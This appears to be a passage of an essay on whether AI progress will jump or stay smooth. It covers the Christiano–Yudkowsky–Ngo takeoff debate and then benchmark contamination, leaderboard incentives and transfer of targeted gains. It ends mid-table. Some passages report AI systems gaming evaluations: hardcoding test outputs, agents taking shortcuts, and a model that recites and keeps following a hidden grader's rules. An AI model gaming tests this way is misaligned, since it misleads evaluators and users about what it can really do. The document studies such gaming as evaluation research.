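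Rockets and nuclear weapons remain the hardest cases for Shah. He wanted to see numbers for rockets, and AI Impacts has some for missiles. Delivery times across the world fell about thirty-fivefold, and armed forces certainly cared about that measure. Nuclear weapons are the harder case of the two. People had wanted stronger explosives for about a thousand years, and in that time the best ones had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice. The Manhattan Project, which cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, then produced one of the largest jumps in the survey.

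Here the gain came suddenly. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material before it will run. By the time anybody understood that a bomb was possible, building one was worth an enormous effort. Centuries of work on explosives had used up the easy gains from chemistry but none of the gains from fission.

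So Shah's low estimate for AI depends on there being nothing like fission ahead. He says nobody can currently point to anything in AI that should cause such a jump, whereas nuclear weapons and spaceflight seem to have been predictable from the physics. He allows that they may only look that way in hindsight. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether AI has something like fission ahead. As Shah understands him, Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do now.

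## Why researchers may overlook gains that arrive as a jump

Shah cannot name anything in AI that resembles fission, but no physicist could have named fission in 1930 either. Working hard on a metric keeps its progress smooth only if people find improvements soon after they become possible. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo explains why he doubts they will.

### Ngo's two conditions

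Ngo splits Christiano's answer to the ape argument into two claims and thinks Christiano needs both to be true. He is roughly 50% confident that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% confident that people will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems.

The simple change Ngo has in mind for chimpanzees is roughly one that 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. If chimpanzees are that close to having culture, they lack it because evolution wasn't selecting for it. The human leap is then weak evidence about AI research, where researchers do select for the abilities they want. If chimpanzees aren't that close, an animal can evolve culture only once it is already nearly human in other ways. The leap would then have happened even under steady selection for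 culture, and AI could leap for the same reason.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He assigns 45% probability to the one that fits Christiano's view, that evolution didn't select for culture directly. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, so a single gifted animal gains little from it. He assigns 40% to the idea that culture isn't much use until an animal's other mental and social skills are nearly human, and 15% to the idea that culture is too complex for less capable animals to acquire. If culture is of little use or out of reach until those other skills are in place, ability could rise abruptly even when someone is aiming for it throughout.

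Yudkowsky takes human intelligence as proof that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities. Ngo is more cautious. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he thinks human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and diverged too recently, for the underlying algorithms to have changed in a major way, so he prefers explanations that don't need such a change.

One commenter calculated that if Christiano needs both claims, the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so his reply has an 85% chance of failing. Yet Ngo says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explains that his essay argues against a rebuttal of one piece of support for one argument, so even complete success would only put the ape argument back where it started. The calculation also assumes that the two claims are independent, but Ngo says they are closely tied.

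### How a whole field can miss something

Ngo's main historical example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the limits of simple neural networks. After it came out, the AI field dismissed the potential of neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading systems. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted, before seeing a case, that learning from one another would help apes so much. AI researchers do have the human example to copy, but he points out that they haven't learned much from it about how intelligence works.

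Christiano can answer this with AI Impacts' survey, which found that important metrics in other fields rarely jumped, even though those fields presumably overlooked big ideas too. Ngo replies that AI differs from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the designing, and people contribute only at a high level. Nobody can explain most of the numbers inside a neural network the way an engineer can explain why each beam in a bridge is there. Researchers' hunches about what would help are therefore only loosely connected to what makes the system work, which makes it easier to miss something important.

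Developers also train on what they can measure. Suppose a company wants an AI system that chooses good research projects. It can't grade those choices quickly, so it trains the system on exam questions and hopes that the skill carries over. The ability it wants then changes only as a by-product, much as the altitude of the Paris Gun's shells rose with the gun's range. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification". He finds it plausible that developers will reach AGI by training on the most easily measured tasks that seem to require high intelligence. He says GPT-3 was developed this way. In that case, aiming for useful AI would do little to prevent a jump.

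Christiano accepts that a single training run can go wrong like this, but says the field as a whole hasn't. Ngo finds that plausible for the past, but expects the problem to grow as systems become more general, much as many researchers expect more capable AI systems to pursue unintended goals more often. He does concede one reason to expect smooth progress. People can fill in for the skills an AI lacks, which nobody does for a wild animal, so an AI with large gaps can still be valuable.

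### What happens when an idea comes late

The size of the jump also depends on how an idea combines with computing power, which has been growing exponentially. Ngo asks whether the two are *substitutes* or *complements*. If they are substitutes, an idea matters less when more computing power is available, so steady growth in computing power smooths out progress even though ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an idea matters more when more computing power is available, so the later it arrives, the bigger the jump.

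Suppose, for example, that performance equals computing power, which doubles every year. Someone could find a new idea when performance is 10 units, or four years later, when it is 160.

| What the idea does | Found at 10 units | Found at 160 units |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 units | 10 → 20, a year ahead of trend | 160 → 170, a month ahead |
| Doubles performance | 10 → 20, a year ahead | 160 → 320, a year ahead |
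| Doubles performance at 10 units and quadruples it at 160 | 10 → 20, a year ahead | 160 → 640, two years ahead |

An idea that multiplies performance by a fixed factor brings a much larger absolute gain if it comes late, but it puts the field no further ahead in years. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, so by its measure the jump grows only if the multiplier rises with computing power. Ngo's argument predicts bigger discontinuities only if ideas complement computing power in this stronger way, and it isn't obvious that most ideas in AI do.

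His best guess is that ideas and computing power used to be substitutes. Researchers wrote their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which saved the machine work. They now rely more on general methods that improve with more computing power, so he thinks ideas and computing power have probably become complements. He is very uncertain about this. He would also rather compare AI with fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling quickly, such as DNA sequencing, than with technology in general.

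### Whether evolution was trying

Shah thinks Ngo has misread the comparison with evolution. Ngo treats evolution and AI researchers as clumsy searchers that can miss something big. Shah replies that "evolution wasn't trying" to produce culture, whereas AI developers will be trying to make useful systems, and intelligence is plainly useful. Even if people searched as blindly as evolution, he would expect smooth progress as long as they judged each system by its usefulness. He also finds it odd to expect more jumps from less insightful researchers, since deep understanding made nuclear weapons possible.

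Ngo answers that culture eventually proved enormously good for fitness, so we can say either that evolution didn't aim for culture or that it aimed for fitness and did so badly. Shah grants that neither description is false but thinks the second is useless for prediction, because the same reasoning would imply that his physicist who ended up good at algebra had been working towards algebra all along.

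Shah and Ngo also disagree about a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of our ancestors, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting it to be about as abrupt.

Shah's reply is a good answer to the idea that AI developers will repeat evolution's particular mistake. It is weaker against Ngo's more modest claim that people are clever enough to find powerful changes but will spend long periods looking in the wrong direction, because a field that wants useful systems can still spend years on the wrong method. In the simple model, where 2 points of new gains become available each year, a fifteen-year delay would leave 30 points unused. If a task otherwise improves by 4 points a year, gaining those 30 at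 once would put progress on it seven and a half years ahead of trend.

### AlphaGo and thinly funded ideas

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether performance jumps when an important idea arrives. Christiano expects a slightly worse system to come first and have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky objects that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. He asks which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

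Yudkowsky takes another example from nuclear chain reactions, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If a million neutrons start out with a factor of 0.999, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations, but with a factor of 1.001 there are about 22 billion. He thinks AI systems that improve themselves could cross a similar threshold, with few visible results beforehand. Christiano rejects that model of AI outright. The model also requires a feedback loop, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary idea that makes a system somewhat better.

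Yudkowsky and Christiano's main example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Yudkowsky says it contained very little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. Christiano points out that a program written mostly by one person had been among the strongest until a large lab took up the game. That fits his view of neglected measures, and he estimates that the jump was worth only a few years' progress. He thinks that by the time AI transforms the economy, any newcomer would face an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

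Yudkowsky and Christiano both allow that a burst of spending could explain AlphaGo, but they disagree about whether the route to powerful AI will attract as little funding as Go did. Yudkowsky notes that other companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no other medium-sized team with a corporation's computing power was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He thinks somebody could likewise spend $1 billion on the right approach to AGI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He accuses Christiano of assuming that AI will have no "secrets" left, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could know but few do.

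Whether a field is crowded depends on how we define it. By 1903, balloons and airships had made flight a fairly crowded field, but few people were working on heavier-than-air machines. After any jump, a defender of the smooth view can say that the successful niche was uncrowded. To avoid this problem, Christiano claims that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in large fields people notice it and invest well before it catches up. A forecaster can then extend the performance curves of both approaches and see where they cross.

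A critic replied that an approach that starts poorly attracts little money, which leaves more room for fast improvement once people switch to it. That seems right, but the size of the effect depends on how soon they switch. Secrecy can also make gradual progress look sudden to outsiders, as may have happened with AlphaGo at DeepMind. Christiano acknowledged that a private project can do twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, though he thought this was becoming rarer.

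### Whether ideas show up in the records

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system might not work until its developers learned about *batch normalisation*, a technique that keeps the signals in a neural network within a steady range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects. But he argued that the leading teams have already made the easy improvements, so the best results in the field don't jump this way.

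Christiano thinks big jumps are rare even in small fields that study algorithms. Researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He roughly guesses that big jumps account for 10% of progress on problems people care about, counting every doubling equally. By that estimate, if the algorithms for some problem became 1,000 times faster, jumps would account for a factor of about 2 and small steps for a factor of about 500. He admits that his knowledge here isn't deep.

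One critic offered sorting as an example of sudden progress. A simple method called insertion sort needs hundreds of billions of comparisons to put a million items in order, while merge sort needs about 20 million. But John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse wrote down insertion sort, so nobody had to spend decades using the slow method. The critic conceded that performance changes more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes work.

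The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is harder to interpret. Christiano doesn't think its arrival made the graphs jump much, partly because it came before people had started testing systems on the tasks where it helped most. Yudkowsky accepts that account. He says a dangerous technology might also do little to improve results on existing tests, then improve much faster on tasks that few people were tracking. If so, established metrics that have risen smoothly may leave out some of the gains that matter most.

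A test case came up within weeks. The program EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought at first that this might refute Christiano's view, because he suspected at least a tenfold improvement. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that the more data-efficient version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements. Another fourfold gain would be only about four months ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky agreed that a gain of this size did not challenge Christiano's view, though both considered the estimate unsettled.

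How the gain came about may matter more than its size. Christiano noted that the new program largely combined existing methods, and that learning from so few frames hadn't been a focus of MuZero. The AI researcher Beth Barnes heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the technique before they cared about learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and apparently ignored it for a while. This account is second-hand, but it is a small example of a useful method going unused until somebody targeted the right metric.

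### How the contest for records smooths a curve

Christiano takes a smooth record as a sign that researchers collect gains quickly. Ryan Greenblatt offers a different explanation in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. The best results on ImageNet, the image-recognition contest, rose smoothly for years, although Greenblatt lists only about ten factors that still mattered much to the best systems. Growing computing power smoothed the curve somewhat, and he thinks researchers' incentives did too.

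A team that beats the record can publish a notable paper. Beating it by a wide margin takes more months of tuning and may not bring much more credit, so the team often stops once it is ahead. The next team starts from that method, gets a little more of the possible gain, and stops too. One large advance then appears on a graph of record scores as a series of small steps.

Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, which he considers a fairly large advance because removing it would greatly harm the models of his time, even after developers had readjusted everything else. Yet the paper that introduced it reported a top-5 error of 4.82%, only slightly below the previous best of 4.94%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label isn't among a program's five best guesses. The improvement cut mistakes by about 2.4%. Larger gains were still possible on the benchmark, since a later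 system got over 99% right.

Greenblatt infers that the researchers probably stopped because they had the record, but he offers no direct evidence of their thinking. Batch normalisation may also have been worth less in 2015 than it became once others had designed networks around it. He names one likely exception to his rule, the ResNet family of networks, which seems to have beaten the record by a large margin because doing so was easy.

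If he is right, a benchmark score can rise smoothly while large gains remain available. Suppose a new method could add 10 points, but each team that breaks the record takes only 2 of them, and two teams break the record each year. The score rises by 4 points a year, and the whole gain takes two and a half years to appear. Now suppose a company that earns money from every extra point gets all 10 in six months. It is then two years ahead of trend without having discovered anything new. This is why Greenblatt warns against assuming that smooth benchmark trends mean smooth progress in a future with much more investment and different incentives.

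Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about machine translation. He imagined perhaps 300 programmers worldwide working on it, most of them applying existing techniques to another language or making a small change to beat the record by 1.2% and publish. He thought existing technology could probably produce a much better translator, and that people could keep missing this for a very long time. Christiano asked why, in that case, the same neglect would be so much more likely for transformative AI than for translation.

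Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that incentives would change much. One expected that before AGI arrives, many people will be working hard for even tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology, on whatever general measure they have chosen. That work would continue to smooth progress. A reply suggested that a jump might still come from a simple, powerful idea discovered late, however hard everybody works on the known ones.

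The commenters have a good point about effort, but a company's rewards differ from an academic's. A customer who pays for fewer errors will pay more for a large improvement than for a record set by a small margin. Commercial incentives can also make public progress look smoother, because a company may achieve a whole gain in private and release it in stages. Christiano expects the size of the steps to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

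### Telling overlooked gains from steady harvesting

A smooth curve can't settle the matter by itself, since it is consistent both with researchers collecting gains promptly and with a large reserve of gains that nobody has touched. Yudkowsky and Christiano also struggled to find predictions where they clearly disagreed, though they later made a bet about the mathematics olympiad.

| Observation | If researchers overlook large gains | If they harvest gains steadily |
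|---|---|---|
| Age of the methods behind a new record | Often years old and publicly known | Mostly recent |
| Independent discovery | One team finds the gain long before others | Several teams find it within months |
| Six more months of tuning on a record-holding system | Large further improvement | Little beyond the usual trend |
| A well-funded newcomer | Moves the record a long way | Roughly matches the leaders |
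| Old models with newly discovered methods | Much better than anybody had realised | Only slightly better |

If a record-holding method improves a lot with further tuning, that would support Greenblatt's account, in which researchers know about the gain but don't pursue it, as much as Ngo's, in which they haven't noticed it. Checking the method's age and asking the researchers why they stopped can help to distinguish the two.

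To test whether ideas and computing power are complements, developers could train small and large models with and without the same new method. If the method cuts the computing power needed by half at every size, finding it late doesn't make the jump larger, measured in years of progress. If it cuts the computing power needed by half for small models and by nine-tenths for large ones, finding it late does make the jump larger.

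EfficientZero gives mixed results on these tests. Its main ingredients already existed, and DeepMind had reportedly set a similar technique aside, which fits Ngo's account of people looking elsewhere. But DeepMind researchers also published a very similar method the same year, so the gain would soon have been made without EfficientZero.

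## Why a jump in a score may not be a jump in capability

Christiano and Ngo disagree about how quickly researchers find real improvements. But a score can also jump when capability has barely improved. Once people make a measure a target, it stops being a good measure, a problem usually called *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them to set policy.

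In the simple model, a benchmark can become less reliable in the same way. When no developer targets it, scores differ mainly because of general ability, so they are a fair guide to performance on other tasks. Once some developers target it, scores also differ because of task-specific gain. A score of 73% could then come from a strong model with no training aimed at the benchmark or from a weaker model with a lot of it.

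### Cheating, practice and luck

The crudest way to raise a score is to train on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many test questions appear. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, describes less obvious ways. Test questions may be near-copies of training questions, or both may come from the same source. A developer can also learn about a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score.

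Developers can also train a model on similar tasks without showing it the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this openly. Its method scores 10 million documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, trains a program to predict scores for billions more, and uses the scores to choose the training text.

Some systems exploit the way a test is marked. Suppose a coding test checks a sorting program on five lists. A program that stores the five sorted lists will pass, but it can't sort any other list.

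A developer can raise its reported score just by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent random error of about 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 3 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, it will seem to have made progress.

Researchers agree that training on test questions is wrong. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses "training on the test task" to mean practice on similar tasks, and does not class it as malpractice. The paper compares it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban this training, and other athletes took it up.

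### What leaked questions do to a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four public base models, models that have had their initial large-scale training but no post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval with their official solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

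The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

This adjustment may be too harsh. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ERNIE reproduced 80% of the questions, and the adjustment cut its score from 91% to 17%. Those 17 points all come from the other fifth of the questions, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. It may be able to solve most of these problems, in which case the leak may have added only a few points to its score, or it may have memorised other questions that the check missed, in which case the leak may have added many more.

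*Benchleaking* also repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that can carry out programming tasks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden marking program checks. It mentioned hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during ordinary attempts, while its predecessor did so in 1. Choirs have fairly standard vocal ranges, so a good guess might explain the Bach example. In another of Schaeffer and Räuker's tests, the model kept following a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as guessing.

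### Giving every model the same practice

Leaks can be detected, but it is much harder to tell how much a model has been trained on tasks similar to the test, because developers rarely publish their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model on the same task examples before comparing them.

They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fitted this equation:

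score = chance level + a × max(0, log(computing power) − threshold) + θ × new

Here "computing power" is the amount used in the initial training, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. The researchers chose November 2023 because developers began around then to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the initial training. Moving the date by two months either way made little difference.

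Newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models had no measurable lead on either test. The GSM8K estimate is less precise, but even the top of its margin of error, a lead of about 6 points, is far below 19.

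Further experiments point to practice as the explanation. When the researchers trained only some of the older models on the practice data, those models gained a lead similar to that of the newer ones. Training both groups then removed the lead. The researchers also reformatted two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). Both normally score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability, and in that format newer models had no significant lead. When the same questions listed the options by letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. It seems the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge.

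The results on harder tests are more mixed. Equal practice removed the lead on GPQA and MuSR. But it reduced the lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, and both remaining leads were statistically significant. The practice may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, since its questions have ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant.

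These results show that anybody could have raised older models' scores a lot on both tests with little computing power. All the practice took about 10,000 hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly 180 hours per model, and many older models that had been guessing gained ten points or more. The simple model predicts this jump when a metric becomes a target, but a forecaster can learn little about general ability from it. Once every model had practised, the apparent progress since November 2023 in what models achieve with a given amount of computing power shrank to a sixth of its size, by the researchers' measure. The results don't show that the newer models' gains were fake, since a model that works through 600,000 maths problems may well learn some maths.

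### Practice and sudden abilities

The same experiment is relevant to the dispute about emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues traced most of these abilities to all-or-nothing marking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried partial credit on MMLU, using the *Brier score*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and still found the sharp rise.

Without practice, older models needed about 10²² computing operations of initial training to beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰, a seventeenth as much. Scores also rose more steadily with computing power. A straight line against its logarithm explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63% without practice.

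The small models apparently had some of the ability all along but couldn't handle the format of the test. The way a test is marked and an unfamiliar format can each make steady progress look sudden, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Practice lowered the threshold on MMLU but didn't remove it, so some of the suddenness could be real. Forecasters should train small models on a task before extrapolating from them, because without that training a small model may score no better than chance even when progress is already under way.

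### The same test on reasoning models

A weakness of equal practice is that the result depends on what the models practise on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on 500 maths problems varied by over 16% depending on the practice data.

They therefore designed a method that needs only one solved example. They first train the model on that example, then have it answer each test question many times and reward whichever answer it gives most often. They give the model no other correct answers.

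Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for mathematics, on test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with itself. They did the same with several versions of the model that other teams had already trained further for reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After all the models had received the new training, the lead almost disappeared. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself adds no new facts, so the original must have had most of the ability already. Training on test questions might inflate scores even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

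One group of models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, did keep a consistent advantage. They were trained on the outputs of a stronger model, so some of the reported gains in reasoning are real. The experiments used small models and don't show how much of the lead of today's largest reasoning models comes from familiarity with the tests.

### Why developers keep practising

Developers practise for tests partly because a high rank brings customers and attention. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed underlying quality, which the developers all know but the benchmark's designer doesn't. The designer moves first and decides how much practice, if any, to give every model before the test. The developers then choose, all at once, how much extra practice to give their own models:

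score = v(quality, shared practice + own practice)

payoff = reward for rank − cost of own practice

The function v must meet three conditions: a better model scores higher after the same practice, practice brings diminishing returns, and the extra practice a weaker model needs to match a better one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has one, nobody practises and the models rank in order of quality. The proof starts with the developer in last place, which is spending resources on practice that doesn't improve its rank, so it stops. The developer above it has the better model and no longer needs practice to stay ahead, so it stops too, and so on up to first place.

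This arrangement lasts only if nobody can profit by overtaking the developer just above:

cost of just overtaking ≥ reward for the higher rank − reward for the present rank

If this fails for even one pair, the game has no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth $5 million more than second, and the weaker model can take it with $1 million of practice. Its developer spends the money. The stronger model's developer responds with enough practice that retaking first place would cost its rival more than $5 million. The rival stops spending, so the stronger model's developer has no reason to keep spending either. Once it stops, the rival can take first place for $1 million again. Spending never reaches a stable level, and the leader at any moment may just be whichever model practised last.

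Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. But their proof covers only benchmarks where a higher rank is worth more than it costs, and they didn't measure the rewards on any real leaderboard. This condition is most likely to hold where the top scores are close together, which often happens as a benchmark nears saturation.

Their remedy is *tune-before-test*, which means giving every model the same practice before the test. It works because practice has diminishing returns. In their fitted curves, performance depends on the logarithm of total practice, so a weaker model has to multiply its practice to catch up with a stronger one, rather than add a fixed amount. Suppose the weaker model needs 18 extra training steps to catch up when neither has practised. If both learn equally fast, it will need about 54,000 extra steps once both have had 3,000. Better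 models also tended to learn faster, which further increases the number of extra steps a weaker model needs.

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. For five Qwen2.5 models on this test, Chen and colleagues estimate that the least practice needed to change any ranking rises from 18 steps to 384,668. The larger number comes from extending a curve more than a hundred times beyond the data, so its exact value means little, but the increase is believable.

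Tune-before-test has two drawbacks. The evaluator must be able to train every model, so companies that sell access to a model without releasing it would have to allow this. The method also ranks models by what they can do after that training, and a customer who will use a model as it comes may care more about the ordinary score.

### Keeping the test private

Equal practice can't help with abilities that a benchmark doesn't test. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 proposal by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, addresses that problem. If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, developers have no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues suggest that the evaluator keep its pool of tasks secret and draw from it at random. Developers who can't predict the tasks do best by improving on everything that might come up.

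Suppose an evaluator has tests only for maths and coding, but a developer thinks it may have one for legal advice too. The developer will then also work on legal advice, but only as long as it overestimates what the evaluator can test.

The secret also leaks out over time. Drawing more tasks per round makes scores less noisy but reveals the pool sooner. Under certain assumptions about what the developer believes at the start, Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss in socially useful performance:

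loss ≤ 4B × kt ÷ (kt + N)

Here k is the number of tasks per round, t the number of rounds, N the number of possible tasks, and B the largest difference in score that two models can have on any task. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only while kt is less than a third of N. With 400 possible tasks, the guarantee is useful for 33 rounds if the evaluator draws four tasks per round, but for only four rounds if the evaluator draws 32.

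The proposed solution is to keep finding abilities that the tests miss and adding tasks for them. In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, the loss kept growing without these updates, but peaked and then fell with them. In practice, updates can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check.

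### How much of a targeted gain transfers

Some targeted gains clearly carry over to other tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. They tested it on six benchmarks. None of the training tasks came from or overlapped with those benchmarks, and four of the benchmarks came out after they had collected the tasks.

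| Benchmark | Before | After | Newer than the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | No |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Yes |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | Yes |

Leaks can't easily explain gains on tests that didn't exist yet. The model also improved on two benchmarks that used a harness it had never trained with. Some of the gains rest on only a few tasks, however. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon came from completing 5 tasks out of 20 instead of 1. The results come from a single training run, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

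The researchers attribute the transfer to the model learning to finish its work. Before training, a typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. In the attempts they compared, the untrained model dropped requirements or broke working features, and the trained model avoided these mistakes. The habit of finishing work is useful in almost any programming task. All-or-nothing marking probably also makes the improvement look larger, because an attempt that goes from passing 86% of the checks to passing all of them changes from a fail to a pass.

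In other studies, only part of the gain transferred. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a model on long office tasks. The model gained 17.5 points on new tasks of the same kind, but only 9.6 and 3.5 points on two outside tests of tool use. Mehta and colleagues report that its score on SWE-Bench Pro also rose, from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no programming tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) examined "skills" that automatic methods developed for AI agents through practice. Of the 21 skills that helped on the practice tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it, and 3 brought no gain.

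Altered versions of a well-known test give another estimate. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. When *Benchleaking* ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, so both kept about four-fifths of their original scores. The altered tasks may also be harder, which would explain some of the drop. Neither comparison can rule this out, because neither includes a model that developers had never trained for this kind of test.

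Together these results suggest that partial transfer is common, but they don't give a general rate, because a point on one benchmark doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on another, and many of the tests are related. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, discloses that its training tasks were inspired by one of the outside benchmarks and reused some of its software, and that the researchers had looked at that benchmark's leaderboard when they chose their model. They therefore claim only that their model improved on tests whose tasks they had kept out of training.

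### One common factor, and its limits

Another argument for expecting transfer is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why Ho and colleagues' single ability number worked fairly well. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings, including work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which a common factor dominated scores after every model had the same practice. If one general ability lies behind most scores, a big gain on one benchmark might suggest gains on the rest.

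Scores on different tests share a common factor, but a gain from targeting one test can leave that factor almost unchanged. The factor describes how models differ from one another, mostly because some are larger or better trained. Similarly, pupils who are good at maths are often good at reading too, yet a month of past maths papers won't do much for their reading.

The factor also misses a lot. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted ability scales to the results of 102 models and found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all of them. *SkillEval* (2026) used three benchmarks to build skill profiles of 3,811 models, then used the profiles to predict results on two other benchmarks. Across the two combined, the predictions were no better than chance. They worked on MuSR, which requires reasoning in several steps, as one of the original three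 does, but failed on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

*SkillEval* also reports that on 38% of the questions held back for testing, at least one small model did better than the model that was strongest overall. With thousands of models in the comparison, some small ones will get a hard question right by luck, so this is weaker evidence of specialised skill than it seems.

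The common factor is more useful for detecting when a metric has been targeted, as in Ho and colleagues' comparison of Claude and Gemini models. A score far above what a model's other scores predict can reflect targeting, but it can also reflect a real speciality. A new test of the same ability can help distinguish them.

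## Which important AI capabilities are already targets

An unusually high score is only weak evidence of what a developer trained for. The developer's stated goals, the training tasks it buys and the results it chooses to announce are better evidence. Christiano's argument depends on which abilities people already work on, because effort can smooth progress only on those.

Developers target a capability directly when they train on that kind of work and measure the result. They target it through a proxy when they train on something easier to grade and hope the improvement carries over, as Ngo expects them to do on the way to AGI. They do hardly any deliberate work on other capabilities. Developers rarely publish their training data, so each classification in the table is a judgement.

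| Capability | How developers target it | What they mostly train on or measure | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Directly | Tasks with tests that a program can run | Needs that nobody wrote a test for |
| Mathematics | Directly | Problems with known answers or checkable proofs | Choosing questions worth asking |
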